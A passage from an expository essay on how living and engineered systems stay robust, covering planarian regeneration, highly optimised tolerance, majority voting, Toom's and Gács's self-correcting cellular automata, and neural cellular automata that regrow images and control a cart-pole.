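Modularity, the division of a system into largely separate units, also limits damage by stopping it from spreading. But the units still have to exchange signals, and the connections between them can become a bottleneck. In the innate immune system, the body's fast general defence against infection, many kinds of signal enter a small core of molecules, which then triggers many kinds of response. Biologists call this a bow-tie architecture. *Respiratory viral infections and host responses* explains that parts on either side can replace one another but the core is rigid, and that a mutation disabling a core gene such as IRF7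 can cause severe illness. Such mutations are extremely rare, but viruses have evolved to attack the core. Respiratory syncytial virus, for example, blocks several core molecules and so blocks the production of interferons, which are antiviral signals. Like the unevenly connected networks of Albert and colleagues, this system withstands the random loss of parts much better than a targeted attack.

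### Worms with two heads

If someone cuts a planarian flatworm into pieces, each piece regrows what is missing in about two weeks. Electrical signals help the cells establish which end should grow a head. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* recounts how, in the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams used such signals to control the head-to-tail direction of regenerating pieces.

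All cells maintain a voltage across their outer membrane. Channels called gap junctions connect neighbouring cells and let charged particles pass between them, so the voltage of one cell influences the voltage of the next. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes an experiment in which researchers used a drug to temporarily block the gap junctions of the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, and the regenerating worms developed two heads. The researchers cut these worms again in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues. The pieces still regenerated as two-headed worms, and so did pieces of those worms.

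The researchers had not altered any genes. A brief disturbance had apparently moved the tissue from one attractor to another, and its self-correction then restored two heads as reliably as it had once restored one. The worm's ability to regenerate was robust to both the cuts and the drug, but only the drug changed the shape it regenerated.

In another species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, blocking the gap junctions caused genetically normal worms to grow heads shaped like those of other species. The study's title, *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, indicates that chance influenced which shape appeared. These tissues could evidently reach several stable outcomes, and their genes alone did not determine which one.

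### Levin's multi-scale competency

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, interprets such results as evidence of multi-scale competency, or problem-solving at every level of an organism from molecular networks to the whole body. He and Pezzulo use a definition of intelligence attributed to William James, the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. A cell regulates its own chemistry on a scale of microns and minutes. Cells that exchange electrical signals form a network that can maintain much larger features, such as the shape of a limb. The network does not need to specify what each cell does, because the cells can solve many local problems themselves. If this is correct, it explains how an organism can cope with an arrangement of parts that evolution never prepared it for.

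Researchers grew tadpoles with eyes on their tails. The optic nerves from these eyes reached the spinal cord but not the brain, yet Pezzulo and Levin report that the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. In other tadpoles, researchers scrambled the organs of the face. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organs moved along unusual paths during metamorphosis and formed largely normal frog faces.

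In another experiment, researchers put planarians in a solution of barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. The worms' heads quickly disintegrated, but new heads then grew that functioned in the same solution. The adaptation involved only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. Pezzulo and Levin emphasise that planarians had not encountered barium before. However, a general response to disrupted potassium levels may have been enough, and the worms' ancestors could have evolved one without exposure to barium.

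A natural objection is that describing tissue as having goals adds nothing to describing it as an ordinary feedback system. A thermostat also brings a room to a set temperature from many starting temperatures, and integral feedback lets bacteria correct an error completely. If tissue works the same way, engineers already have the concepts to describe it.

Pezzulo and Levin largely accept the comparison. By a goal they mean what control theory calls a set point, a state towards which a system steers, and they do not claim that cells are aware of it. They emphasise flexibility. A thermostat has one way of heating a room, while the newt's tubule can form by two mechanisms. They also want researchers to test systems for unexpected flexibility instead of assuming from a system's mechanism that it has none. Hartl and colleagues suggest using the approach to look for a few large-scale controls that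 would change an animal's anatomy without the need to adjust every cell.

The two-headed worms fit this view, since a brief intervention changed the shape that their tissues restored. They fit a feedback circuit with two stable states equally well, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two descriptions. The argument for robustness does not need the language of goals, because the animals recovered whichever description is correct. That language could even mislead readers into thinking that a tissue that corrects one kind of error will correct others. Levin also has a financial interest in the application of these ideas. He disclosed in his paper with Pezzulo that a company that aims to develop bio-inspired AI sponsors research in his laboratory.

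### Tuned for the usual dangers

In *Biological robustness* (2004), the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano argued, as part of a general theory, that organisms and advanced machines achieve robustness through the same principles, and that both have to trade it off against fragility, performance and resource use. The mechanisms he identified include feedback, redundancy and modularity. In *Cancer as a robust system* (2004), he added that a robust system usually loses function gradually when damaged, but may fail catastrophically if something interferes with the mechanisms that make it robust.

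Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, show how this combination of strength and weakness can arise. Their model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each site is empty or holds one tree. If a spark lands on a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of sites that still have a tree afterwards. If the trees are placed at random on a very large grid, the yield cannot exceed about 0.59, because denser forests form a single connected mass that one spark can destroy.

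Carlson and Doyle instead added one tree at a time, always where it would raise the expected yield most. They assumed that sparks were much more common in one corner. The yield rose above 0.9. Empty sites formed firebreaks around compact groups of trees, and these groups were smaller where sparks were more common.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for a simpler forest. Suppose its western and eastern halves have 60 trees each, nine out of ten sparks land in the west, and there are enough firebreaks to divide the forest into eight plots. A spark burns the whole plot it lands in. The best division is six plots of 10 trees in the west and two plots of 30 in the east.

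| Division of the forest | Average loss if 90% of sparks land in the west | Average loss if 90% land in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Six western plots, two eastern | 12 trees | 28 trees |
| Four western plots, four eastern | 15 trees | 15 trees |

Optimisation saves three trees per fire when the sparks follow the expected pattern, but loses 13 if the pattern reverses. It also makes the forest vulnerable to flaws in the firebreaks. If a tree grows in the firebreak between the two eastern plots, a single spark there can burn 60 trees.

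Carlson and Doyle call this highly optimised tolerance. Like the sandpile, their forest has many small disasters and a few very large ones, but the causes are different. The sandpile's avalanches keep the same statistics if its details change, whereas rearranging a few sites in the optimised forest can change its behaviour completely. Designers can partly avoid the fragility by accepting a lower yield in exchange for protection against flaws or several sparks at once.

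The model is not meant to represent any real forest or organism. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, looked for the same pattern in three mathematical models of cell division. They varied the models' parameters at random and measured how strongly the results responded. The fragile mechanisms they identified included targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. This suggests the idea is useful in biology, although the test used models of cells, not real cells.

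### Cancer and autoimmunity

Cancer is a difficult case for any theory that equates robust parts with a robust whole. Pezzulo and Levin describe it as a breakdown of organism-level coordination in which the affected cells can still regulate themselves. Kitano goes further and treats the tumour itself as a robust system. The abilities that help a healthy cell survive stress can help a cancer cell survive treatment. An organism with several levels of competence therefore depends on those levels continuing to work together, and a very robust lower level can endanger the levels above it. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that more elaborate control also brings new ways to fail.

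In autoimmune disease, immune cells still cooperate, but they attack the body's own tissues. Since the body cannot prepare a separate defence for every future infection, it produces immune cells with randomly varied receptors and removes most of those that react to its own tissues. Some escape removal, and in type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the pancreatic cells that produce insulin, recruiting one another and persisting much as they would against a virus. Removing suspect cells more strictly would reduce the risk of such attacks but leave more gaps in the body's defence against unforeseen infections.

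### What evolution contributes

The second premise is that living systems are robust because of local interaction and feedback. The evidence shows that these mechanisms operate in living systems, but not that they are the source of the robustness. Evolution has also selected these mechanisms over a very long time, because organisms whose feedback failed under common conditions left fewer descendants.

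Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which order comes from simple parts and rules, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system acquires order by evolving or learning. They classify Turing patterns as knowledge-in because the activators and inhibitors in living tissue are products of evolution. Chemists have also produced these patterns in reactors that contain nothing alive, but the mathematics guarantees a pattern only if the reaction and diffusion rates fall within the right range. Natural selection has set suitable conditions in animals, as the chemist does in a reactor.

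*Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity* cites a model that started with randomly connected gene networks and selected those that withstood noise. As the selection pressure increased, the networks developed a smaller, denser core. Neither the random networks nor the selected ones had a central controller, so the lack of one cannot explain why the selected networks were more robust.

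In *Engineering Emergence*, Stepney, Polack and Turner warn engineers against believing that removing central control is enough to obtain fault tolerance, an approach they call "more a recipe for anarchy than for emergence". They point out that biological systems became robust through millions of years of evolution. One of their own examples shows that emergent properties can be fragile. They consider the execution of a computer program an emergent property of the flow of electrons, yet a small disturbance can easily derail it.

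Selection does not have to specify every robust feature separately. In Fiete's model, the number of modules stays constant at different sizes although no gene specifies where one module ends and the next begins. The tadpoles with scrambled faces also recovered from an arrangement their ancestors are unlikely to have experienced. Self-organisation can evidently extend robustness beyond the cases that selection dealt with, but how far is hard to predict. The two-headed worms show that an unusual disturbance can disrupt it even when an ordinary injury does not.

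The second premise is therefore only partly correct. Organisms stay robust through local interaction and feedback, but selection shaped these mechanisms to withstand particular disturbances. Engineers who copy only the decentralised structure leave out the process that made it reliable. They need a substitute for selection, such as training or deliberate design, and have to decide which disturbances the system should withstand.

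## Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Natural selection finds reliable designs by trial and error. For some simple designs, engineers can instead calculate the error threshold, the rate of part failure above which the whole becomes unreliable. Below this threshold, the whole can keep its error rate low and stable, and in some designs adding parts can make that rate as low as needed.

### Majority votes

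Suppose three copies of a device answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. A voter passes on the answer that at least two copies give. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. The probability of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If three copies of a component each make errors independently at a rate of 0.1, taking a majority vote lowers the error rate to 0.028. Feeding three such groups into another vote lowers it to 0.0023, and a third round lowers it to 0.000016. Three rounds take 27 copies, because each round triples the number. Voting helps only if the copies are usually right. If each copy has an error rate of 0.6, a single vote raises it to 0.648.

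Real voters fail too. Suppose each one reverses its output with probability ε. The output is then wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails, which gives

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

To find where the error rate settles after many rounds, it helps to use x = 1 − 2p, the margin by which correct answers exceed wrong ones. The same formula links the magnetisation of an Ising magnet to its share of wrong spins. In terms of x, the equation becomes

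x′ = (1 − 2ε)(3x − x³)/2.

If the margin is small, x³ is negligible and each round multiplies x by 3(1 − 2ε)/2. This factor exceeds 1 only if ε is below 1/6. At higher failure rates the margin shrinks towards zero, and the output ends up no better than a coin toss. Below 1/6, any positive margin approaches the value at which x′ = x, which is given by

x² = 3 − 2/(1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.01, x is about 0.979, so the error rate settles near 0.0103. Almost all the remaining errors come from the last voter.

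| Failure rate of each voter | Error rate after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

More rounds of voting cannot push the error rate below ε, because the last voter can always fail. Von Neumann (1952) got around this limit with multiplexing, which he described in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. Each signal travels on a bundle of wires, and its value is the one most of the wires carry. After each operation, the bundle passes through a restoring stage, where voters reduce the share of wrong wires. If nine wires were each wrong independently with probability 0.0103, five or more would be wrong only about once in 70 million cases. Wider bundles make a wrong majority even rarer.

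Von Neumann regarded error as "an essential part of the process", as important to the design as the intended logic. He was dissatisfied with his treatment of it and thought that error needed a thermodynamic theory. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, recalls that von Neumann was also unhappy because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains to get acceptable reliability.

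### Independent errors

All these figures assume that errors are independent, which von Neumann made part of what he called the simplified probability assumption. Suppose each copy is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but in 1 per cent of cases a shared cause makes all the copies wrong together. With 27 copies and three rounds of perfect voting, the result is wrong about 1 per cent of the time. That is more than 600 times as often as with independent errors, and adding copies cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

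Shared mistakes seriously limit what voting can do for AI. Identical copies of a trained network make the same mistake on the same input, so a vote among them cannot correct it. Networks trained separately on the same data can also share mistakes, such as relying on grass to recognise cows. Voting among language models, which a later section covers, has the same problem.

### Toom's rule

*Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2018) points out that von Neumann's circuits need many connections and a layout that differs from place to place, neither of which a cellular automaton has. Running two automata side by side and comparing them from time to time would not help, because both would have faults by then. Every cell must constantly help correct errors.

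The simplest test is whether unreliable cells can together remember one bit. The cells start as all 0s or all 1s, faults keep changing some of them, and most cells should still have the original value much later. Under Toom's rule, each cell of a square grid takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. According to *Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025), Andrei Toom proved in 1974 that the rule withstands noise, but other researchers had introduced it in 1969 and studied it numerically.

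A three-by-three block of errors shows how the rule works. The cell in the north-east corner is wrong, but both the neighbours it consults are right, so it changes. This exposes the next two cells, and the block wears away diagonally:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4   step 5
# # #    # # .    # . .    . . .    . . .    . . .
# # #    # # #    # # .    # . .    . . .    . . .
# # #    # # #    # # #    # # .    # . .    . . .
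```

The same thing happens to errors of any shape. We can draw a triangle around them with one side facing west, one facing south and one facing north-east. A correct cell just outside the western side has at most one wrong cell in its vote, the one to its east, so it stays correct. The same holds along the southern side, where the only wrong cell can be the one to the north. On the north-eastern side, every wrong cell has correct neighbours to the north and east, so it becomes correct. That side moves inward by one diagonal row at each step until no errors are left. For the three-by-three block, the triangle contains five diagonal rows, which is why correcting it takes five steps.

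A vote among five cells, the cell itself and its four nearest neighbours, does worse, although it looks fairer. The corner cell of the block has two wrong neighbours and is wrong itself, so the wrong value wins three votes to two. Correct cells next to the block have only one wrong neighbour and stay correct. The block therefore remains unless further faults change it. If those faults favour the wrong value, Gács expects the whole grid to lose the information about its starting state. When he wrote, nobody had proved that the five-cell vote preserves this information even if faults favour neither value.

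The speed of correction matters because biased faults make a block of errors expand at a steady rate. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) compares Toom's rule with the Ising magnet. The magnet takes a time proportional to the square of a patch's width to remove a patch of wrong spins, so large patches grow faster than it can shrink them if even a weak field favours them. Under Toom's rule, the time is proportional only to the width. If faults are rare enough, the rule therefore removes patches of any size faster than they can grow, even when all the faults push cells towards the same wrong value.

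Only an infinite grid can store information forever. In a finite grid, enough cells will eventually fail together to flip the majority, but under Toom's rule the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with the grid's size.

Toom's rule can also protect a computation. To run a one-dimensional cellular automaton with N cells reliably for L steps, each cell is replaced with a flat grid of m by m copies. At every step, the machine applies Toom's rule within each grid, then applies the automaton's own rule along each line of corresponding copies across the grids. Gács reports that m has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of N × L. The probability that a given copy is in the wrong state at a given step is then proportional to the fault rate. However, nobody could build such a machine to arbitrary size in physical space, because its corrections are irreversible and give off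 heat, and each cell in the three-dimensional stack would need its own route for the heat to escape.

### Gács's automaton

Local voting fails in a one-dimensional row of cells. If an island of 1s appears in a row of 0s, a cell at the boundary has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and nothing nearby indicates which side is the island. Ising's chain has no lasting magnetisation for a similar reason. Yet some noisy one-dimensional automata can retain information about their initial state indefinitely. Gács (1986) proved this for cells that update together, and his later paper does so for cells that update at random times. Both results refute the positive rates conjecture, which held that every such automaton must eventually lose this information.

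His automaton has several levels of organisation. The cells form blocks, which he calls colonies, and each cell stores its position in its colony and a small part of the colony's shared data. In one of his illustrations, a colony has 31 cells of 12 bits each. Five bits give the cell's position, from 0 to 30, and one holds data. The data bits of the first 12 cells make up the 12-bit state of one larger cell, which can therefore be of the same type as the small ones.

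Over a fixed number of steps, the colony computes the larger cell's next state and uses the shared data to repair its own members. The larger cells also form colonies, which simulate even larger cells, and so on. Damage too extensive for a colony to repair counts as a single fault one level up, where neighbouring colonies can correct it.

Larger cells fail less often because it takes at least two faults to make one fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cell updates contribute to one update of a larger cell. These form about 500,000 pairs, and both members of a pair fail with a probability of at most ε². The larger cell therefore fails with a probability of at most about 500,000ε². If ε is one in ten million, this is five in a billion, and the level above that fails at most about once in 80 billion updates. But if ε is greater than about two in a million, the bound is larger than ε,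 so the argument no longer shows that larger cells are more reliable.

The bound on pairs comes from Gács's definition of noise. For any k cells, whatever has happened before, the probability that all k break the rule in the same step is at most ε^k. This condition is weaker than independence, because faults may depend on one another and on the past. A faulty cell may take any state. Gács compares the noise to an adversary limited only by these inequalities.

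The condition still excludes the shared causes of failure that worry AI designers. It does not hold, for example, against an attacker who can mislead a thousand cells as easily as one. It also covers only transient faults, which change a cell's state but leave its rule intact. The automaton's repairs would not correct a badly trained network, because the network's rule is itself faulty.

Gács's theorem states that for some positive ε, an infinite row can remember a stored bit, in the sense that each cell has the correct value with a probability above 2/3 at all times. It does not promise stability under any amount of noise, as readers sometimes assume. A finite row eventually forgets. For N cells, Gács bounds the probability that a given piece of stored information is wrong at time t by

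dε + tε^h, where h = N^(c/log log N)

and c and d are constants. The first part is a steady background of recent faults. The second grows with time, but in a long row it stays tiny for a very long time, because h increases with N.

Faults can damage colonies as well as their data. If a cell's stored position conflicts with those of its neighbours, the automaton empties the cell and rebuilds it from its surroundings. A misplaced colony is harder to fix. Suppose faults erase two adjacent colonies and create a new one in the middle of the gap. The new colony's cells have consistent positions, and nothing at its edges shows which colony is misplaced. Such a colony, which reminded Gács of viruses and cancer, disappears only if its own cells help remove it, so he also had to provide rules for misplaced colonies.

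The construction is enormously complex. The paper with the proof is more than 150 pages long, and Gács remarks that in one dimension, preserving a single bit seems to require as much organisation as general fault-tolerant computation. Lake and Ro call even implementing it on a computer prohibitively daunting, although researchers have worked on simulating a simpler version by Lawrence Gray.

The automaton is nevertheless proven to correct itself at several levels, and no simpler design is known to work in this setting. Gács also found a version for remembering a small amount of information in which every cell starts in the same state and the hierarchy forms by itself. This supports the third premise, that designers can build such organisation into artificial systems. It gives much less support to the idea that robustness comes easily once the parts interact locally, because Gács had to design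 the rule in great detail.

### Rules found by training

Simpler memories exist in two dimensions, and Pajouheshgar and colleagues looked for more of them. They first considered majority votes among an odd number of cells chosen from a three-by-three neighbourhood, with all cells updating together. They proved that such a vote gives a robust memory unless the chosen cells form a pattern that looks the same after a half turn. A pattern with this symmetry always leaves some blocks of errors in place, however large they are. The five-cell vote has this symmetry, unlike Toom's rule. One of the new rules, called A, takes the majority of a cell's northern, north-eastern, eastern, southern and western neighbours.

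The researchers then looked for rules that are not majority votes. A three-by-three block of two-valued cells has 512 possible patterns, and a rule assigns one of two outputs to each, so there are 2^512 rules, far too many to try. They therefore trained neural cellular automata, whose update rule is a small neural network. Each training run used a 64-by-64 grid that started with large patches of errors. Noise replaced up to 5 per cent of the cells per step, with a varying bias, and training rewarded the network for keeping the original value. The researchers then ran each trained network on all 512 patterns and recorded the outputs, which gave them the complete rule table of an ordinary cellular automaton.

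Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories, and none of these was a majority vote. Most of the other runs learned something like a vote with the half-turn symmetry. Gradient descent can find self-correcting rules that nobody had thought of. With this procedure, however, it usually found a rule that looked sensible but failed against some blocks of errors.

The 37 successes and the error thresholds rest on simulation, not proof. For rule A with cells updating at random times, the threshold was about 26 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent for Toom's rule. These figures are the share of updates that noise replaces with a random value. With unbiased noise, half of the replacements have the value the grid is meant to preserve, so 26 per cent noise means about 13 per cent errors. When all the noise pushed towards one value, rule A's threshold fell to about 4 per cent, so it still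 withstood errors, but only about a third as many.

Below the threshold, the researchers expected failures to become exponentially rarer as the grid grows, and their simulations of rule A matched this. Doubling the grid's width roughly squares the small probability that the majority flips during a run. However, simulations of finite grids cannot establish that the memory time grows without limit.

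All 37 memories still worked when cells updated at random times, although the training runs had updated all cells together. The researchers also changed entries in the rule tables at random. For rule A and two of the learned rules, the chance that the rule could still remove blocks of both kinds stayed at one half or more until they had changed at least about 50 of the 512 entries. This test used grids without noise, but it suggests that some self-correcting rules also tolerate permanent flaws in the rule.

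Another learned rule, D, has memory only when there is noise. Without noise, small islands of one value persist in a background of the other, but a moderate amount of suitably biased noise breaks them up. The mean-field approximation wrongly predicts order in the Ising chain, but for D and two other learned rules it wrongly predicts no memory at any noise level, because it ignores the local patterns on which their error correction depends.

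Each of these rules preserves only one bit. Pajouheshgar and colleagues point out that some simple cellular automata behave in strikingly lifelike ways, but that nobody has carefully examined how well that behaviour withstands noise.

### Memory without a clock

Toom's proof assumes that all cells update at the same moment. This requires a clock that reaches every cell and never fails. Lake and Ro object to the clock because it is a central component in a system that should not have one. Without it, cells update at random times, and a cell may respond to the old or new states of its neighbours.

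Some memories fail when cells update at random times instead of all together, while others depend on random timing. Pajouheshgar and colleagues altered their rules so that a cell switches from 0 to 1 if its whole neighbourhood is 0. A grid of 0s then turns into a grid of 1s in one step if all cells update together. But if they update at random times, the neighbours of the first cell to switch usually correct it before the change spreads, and the memory survives at low noise.

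Lake and Ro designed a family of rules that remove errors by squeezing them. In their rule R, 0s spread north and south on even steps, and 1s spread east and west on odd steps. A three-by-three island of 0s among 1s first grows to five cells tall, then narrows to one cell wide, then grows to seven tall, and disappears on the fourth step. The number of wrong cells goes from 9 to 15, then 5, 7 and 0, so an increase in errors does not always mean that correction is failing.

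Lake and Ro proved that their four types of squeezing rule are robust if all cells update together. For random update times, they relied on simulations. Three types still worked, but the fourth quickly lost its memory even without noise.

*Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) supplies the missing proof that rule R works without a clock. Gray had already proved this for Toom's rule, but his method does not cover rule R, where the same surroundings can turn a cell into either a 0 or a 1, depending on which operation happens first. Chakraborty and Lee divide space and time into large blocks and compare them with a simpler automaton that reliably erases errors. As the blocks get larger, the cells inside them match the simpler automaton with rare exceptions. These are sparse in much the same sense as Gács's faults, in that the probability that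 they occur in all of k given blocks is at most q^k for a small q. Toom's theorem then guarantees that rule R preserves its memory.

The proof covers weak noise that favours one value, and it allows the two operations to occur at somewhat different rates. Chakraborty and Lee also introduce a new process that is robust in both two and three dimensions, whereas rule R loses its memory in three. Local error correction can therefore work without a central clock, but researchers have to prove this for each type of rule.

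Quantum memories raise the same problem, and the information they must protect is more delicate. Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi (2026), in *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions*, combine Gács's hierarchy with Toom's rule and prove that the resulting system withstands weak noise, including some correlated faults, if its parts update in step. They only outline a version without a clock. Drechsler, Oreg and Aharonov (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Memories from Classical Stochastic Processes*, prove that Toom's rule can protect a quantum code in four dimensions, again with externally timed operations. They know of no proof for quantum memories that run without a clock under local rules that are the same everywhere and at all times, except for systems in thermal equilibrium.

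## Neural cellular automata: learned growth and repair

The trained memories described above preserve only one bit each. In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, the first article in the *Distill* collection, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) had already trained a neural cellular automaton to grow a picture of a lizard from a single cell, maintain its shape and repair it. Later researchers have mostly used this system or a close variant.

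### How the cells work

Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. Three give its red, green and blue values, and a fourth, alpha, is 1 where the picture should be and 0 in the background. The other twelve are hidden channels with no fixed meaning, which the cells can use to signal to one another, much as cells in a tissue exchange chemicals.

At every step, the program does four things:

1. For each cell, it collects the cell's own 16 values and measures how steeply each channel changes across the surrounding 3×3 block, once horizontally and once vertically. This gives 3 × 16 = 48 numbers.
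2. A small neural network turns these 48 numbers into 16 proposed changes, one for each channel.
3. Each cell applies its changes with a probability of one half and otherwise stays as it is.
4. A cell counts as alive if its own alpha value, or that of any of its eight neighbours, is above 0.1. The program sets every channel of all other cells to zero.

The measurements in the first step use fixed formulas called Sobel filters. The horizontal filter subtracts the values on the left from those on the right and counts the middle row twice. If a channel is 0 throughout the left column and 1 throughout the right, the result is 4. Mordvintsev and colleagues chose fixed filters because living cells often rely on chemical gradients to guide development.

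The network has one intermediate layer of 128 units, so it contains 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights, plus a few constants. Every cell uses the same network, so a larger grid needs no additional weights. The last layer's weights start at zero, so an untrained cell does nothing.

The random timing removes the need for a central clock, which Lake and Ro objected to in Toom's proof. Because of the rule about living cells, the picture can only spread outwards from existing cells, and empty space cannot store information. A cell is also not given its position on the grid, so it has to use signals from its neighbours to develop into part of a tail or a foot. These signals travel at most one cell per step.

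### Growing, persisting and repairing

Training starts with one living cell in the middle of an otherwise empty grid. The program runs the automaton for a while and then measures the average squared difference between the result and the target picture. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) used the same procedure with runs of 64 to 96 steps.

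A run of 80 steps is equivalent to a chain of 80 copies of the same small network, each taking the previous copy's output as its input. Backpropagation works backward through this chain to calculate how a slight change in each weight would have affected the final error. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. The error depends only on the final picture, so training does not specify how the cells produce it or what they use the hidden channels for.

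The first version of the system learned only to grow. It reached the target, but when the researchers ran it for longer than in training, some models died out, others kept growing without limit, and a few were almost stable. Training had rewarded the cells for producing the lizard at a certain time but not for keeping it afterwards, so the lizard was a state the system passed through rather than an attractor.

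Longer training runs could solve this problem, but backpropagation has to store every intermediate state, which takes a lot of memory. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead kept a pool of 1,024 states, each starting as a single cell. In each round, the program draws a batch from the pool, replaces the worst state in it with a new single cell, trains on the batch and returns the results to the pool. Many runs therefore start from the result of an earlier run. If the replaced state in a batch of eight were chosen at random, a picture would go through eight runs on average before replacement, or about 640 steps, although backpropagation never covers more than 96 steps at a time. The system also learns to improve the malformed pictures produced early in training.

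This second version kept its picture. The researchers then damaged three models trained with the same settings, removing different halves of each picture or cutting a square from the centre. The lizard regrew strongly, although its training had included no deliberate damage, but the other two models reacted differently. According to Mordvintsev and colleagues, nothing in this training prevents a damaged pattern from growing uncontrollably, failing to respond or destroying itself.

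For the third version, the program also erased a circular patch from the three best pictures in each batch of eight. These models repaired themselves much more consistently, even after rectangular damage, which training had not included.

| Version | Starting states in training | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | A single cell | Reaches the picture, then often dies out or overgrows |
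| Persistent | Single cells and earlier results | Keeps the picture, but repairs damage unpredictably |
| Regenerating | The same, with some pictures damaged | Keeps the picture and repairs most damage |

Local interaction was present in all three versions, so it cannot explain the differences between them. Training on old states made the patterns stable, and training on damaged states made repair dependable. Some robustness appeared without specific training. The persistent lizard could regrow, and when the researchers rotated the cells' filters, the same rule grew a rotated lizard. But in the persistent models, this robustness varied from one picture to another and could only be discovered by testing. The article demonstrates the results with animations and gives no success rates.

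### What happens during repair

Masumori and colleagues examined the hidden channels of eight models trained to regenerate the lizard, each with about 500 living cells once fully grown. A finished lizard looks still, but its hidden channels keep fluctuating. The most active cells change about a hundred times as much per step as the average cell, and they tend to lie near the lizard's edges and protruding parts. The fluctuations continued when the researchers updated every cell at every step, so random update timing alone does not explain them.

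To follow the system as a whole, Masumori and colleagues averaged the 16 channels of each cell and tracked the resulting 500 or so numbers over time. In an undamaged lizard, these numbers kept passing through similar sequences, as long as enough cells updated at each step. Setting all channels to zero within a circle of radius 5 moved the system far from its usual states, and it returned over hundreds of steps. They consider this suggestive evidence that the attractor is a collection of states that the system keeps moving through, even though the visible picture hardly changes. They would need further measurements to classify the dynamics formally.

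They then tested whether the small fluctuations contribute to repair. They drew a larger circle around the damaged area and let all cells inside it update normally. Outside the circle, they blocked any update whose average size was 0.01 or less, which covers most of the activity in an undamaged lizard, and allowed larger updates. With a circle of radius 13 or less, the damaged area recovered significantly less well than usual. At radius 14, where the circle contains about 74 per cent of the living cells, the difference was no longer significant.

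Masumori and colleagues conclude that small updates across much of the lizard help to repair a local wound. Their experiment shows that the repair relies on cells far from the wound, unlike correction under Toom's rule, which is purely local. A second fault elsewhere could therefore interfere with the repair of the first. The experiment does not show that the fluctuations themselves are useful, because it would also have blocked small corrections by distant cells.

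The study also suggests why a model might repair damage without being trained to do so. If training turns the finished picture into an attractor, some damaged pictures will happen to be close enough to it for the system to return. Training with damage would then widen the range of states from which the system recovers. Masumori and colleagues limit their claims to one architecture and one training method, and they tested only one kind of damage.

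### Recovering a function

In *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata*, Horibe, Walker and Risi (2021) tested whether regrowth can restore a machine's function as well as its appearance. Their simulated robots grow from a single cube inside a 9×9×9 grid. Some cubes expand and contract like muscles, and others are passive. They evolved the growth rules by selecting robots that travelled far, then removed one side of three successful robots.

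The rules that had grown the robots failed to regrow them, so Horibe and colleagues evolved a second rule for each robot solely for regrowth and activated it after the damage. The table shows how far each robot then travelled as a share of its original distance.

| Robot | After damage | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged | 67% | 90% |
| Three-legged | 4% | 45% |
| Many-legged | 12% | 27% |

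The three-legged robot matched its original shape in 728 of the 729 grid positions, many of which were empty in both, but recovered less than half of its speed. The researchers suspect that the one missing cube had kept the original robot from spinning. The experiment did not demonstrate self-correction, because the growth rule did not detect the damage and the researchers had to switch to another rule.

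In their follow-up, *Severe Damage Recovery in Evolving Soft Robots through Differentiable Programming* (2022), Horibe, Walker and colleagues used gradient descent to train a single automaton both to grow a given robot and to repair it. They report that the robots regained more than 80 per cent of their function after severe damage.

Control is a harder test because the system has to keep acting while it repairs itself. In *Towards Self-Organized Control*, Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021) used a neural cellular automaton to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard machine-learning exercise. Eight cells in a 32-by-32 grid receive four measurements of the cart and pole, with two cells for each measurement. After 50 to 60 steps, the program pushes the cart left or right, depending on which of two output cells has the higher value. The network has 1,854 adjustable parameters.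 In training, the researchers replaced circular patches of the grid with random values.

Without damage, the pole stayed up for an average of 13,273 decisions. When damage struck once every two decisions on average, right after new measurements arrived, the average fell to 2,598. The grid then had at least 50 steps to recover before the next decision, as it had in training. When damage could strike at any step, the average fell to 392, even though damage was half as frequent, because the grid sometimes had to act before it had finished repairing itself.

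Variengien and colleagues hoped that the duplicate input cells would make the system more robust. In a test with noise and regular damage, the pole normally stayed up for about 740 decisions. Deleting one of the two cells for the pole's angle reduced this to 54, while deleting the other did no apparent harm. The automaton evidently depended on one of the two, so the other did not serve as a spare. These figures come from a single trained model, and the paper reports no comparison with an ordinary neural network under similar damage.

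Other researchers have since used neural cellular automata to generate textures and varied images, and to control simulated bodies. Later sections cover hierarchical versions and versions made of logic gates, which are easier to analyse.

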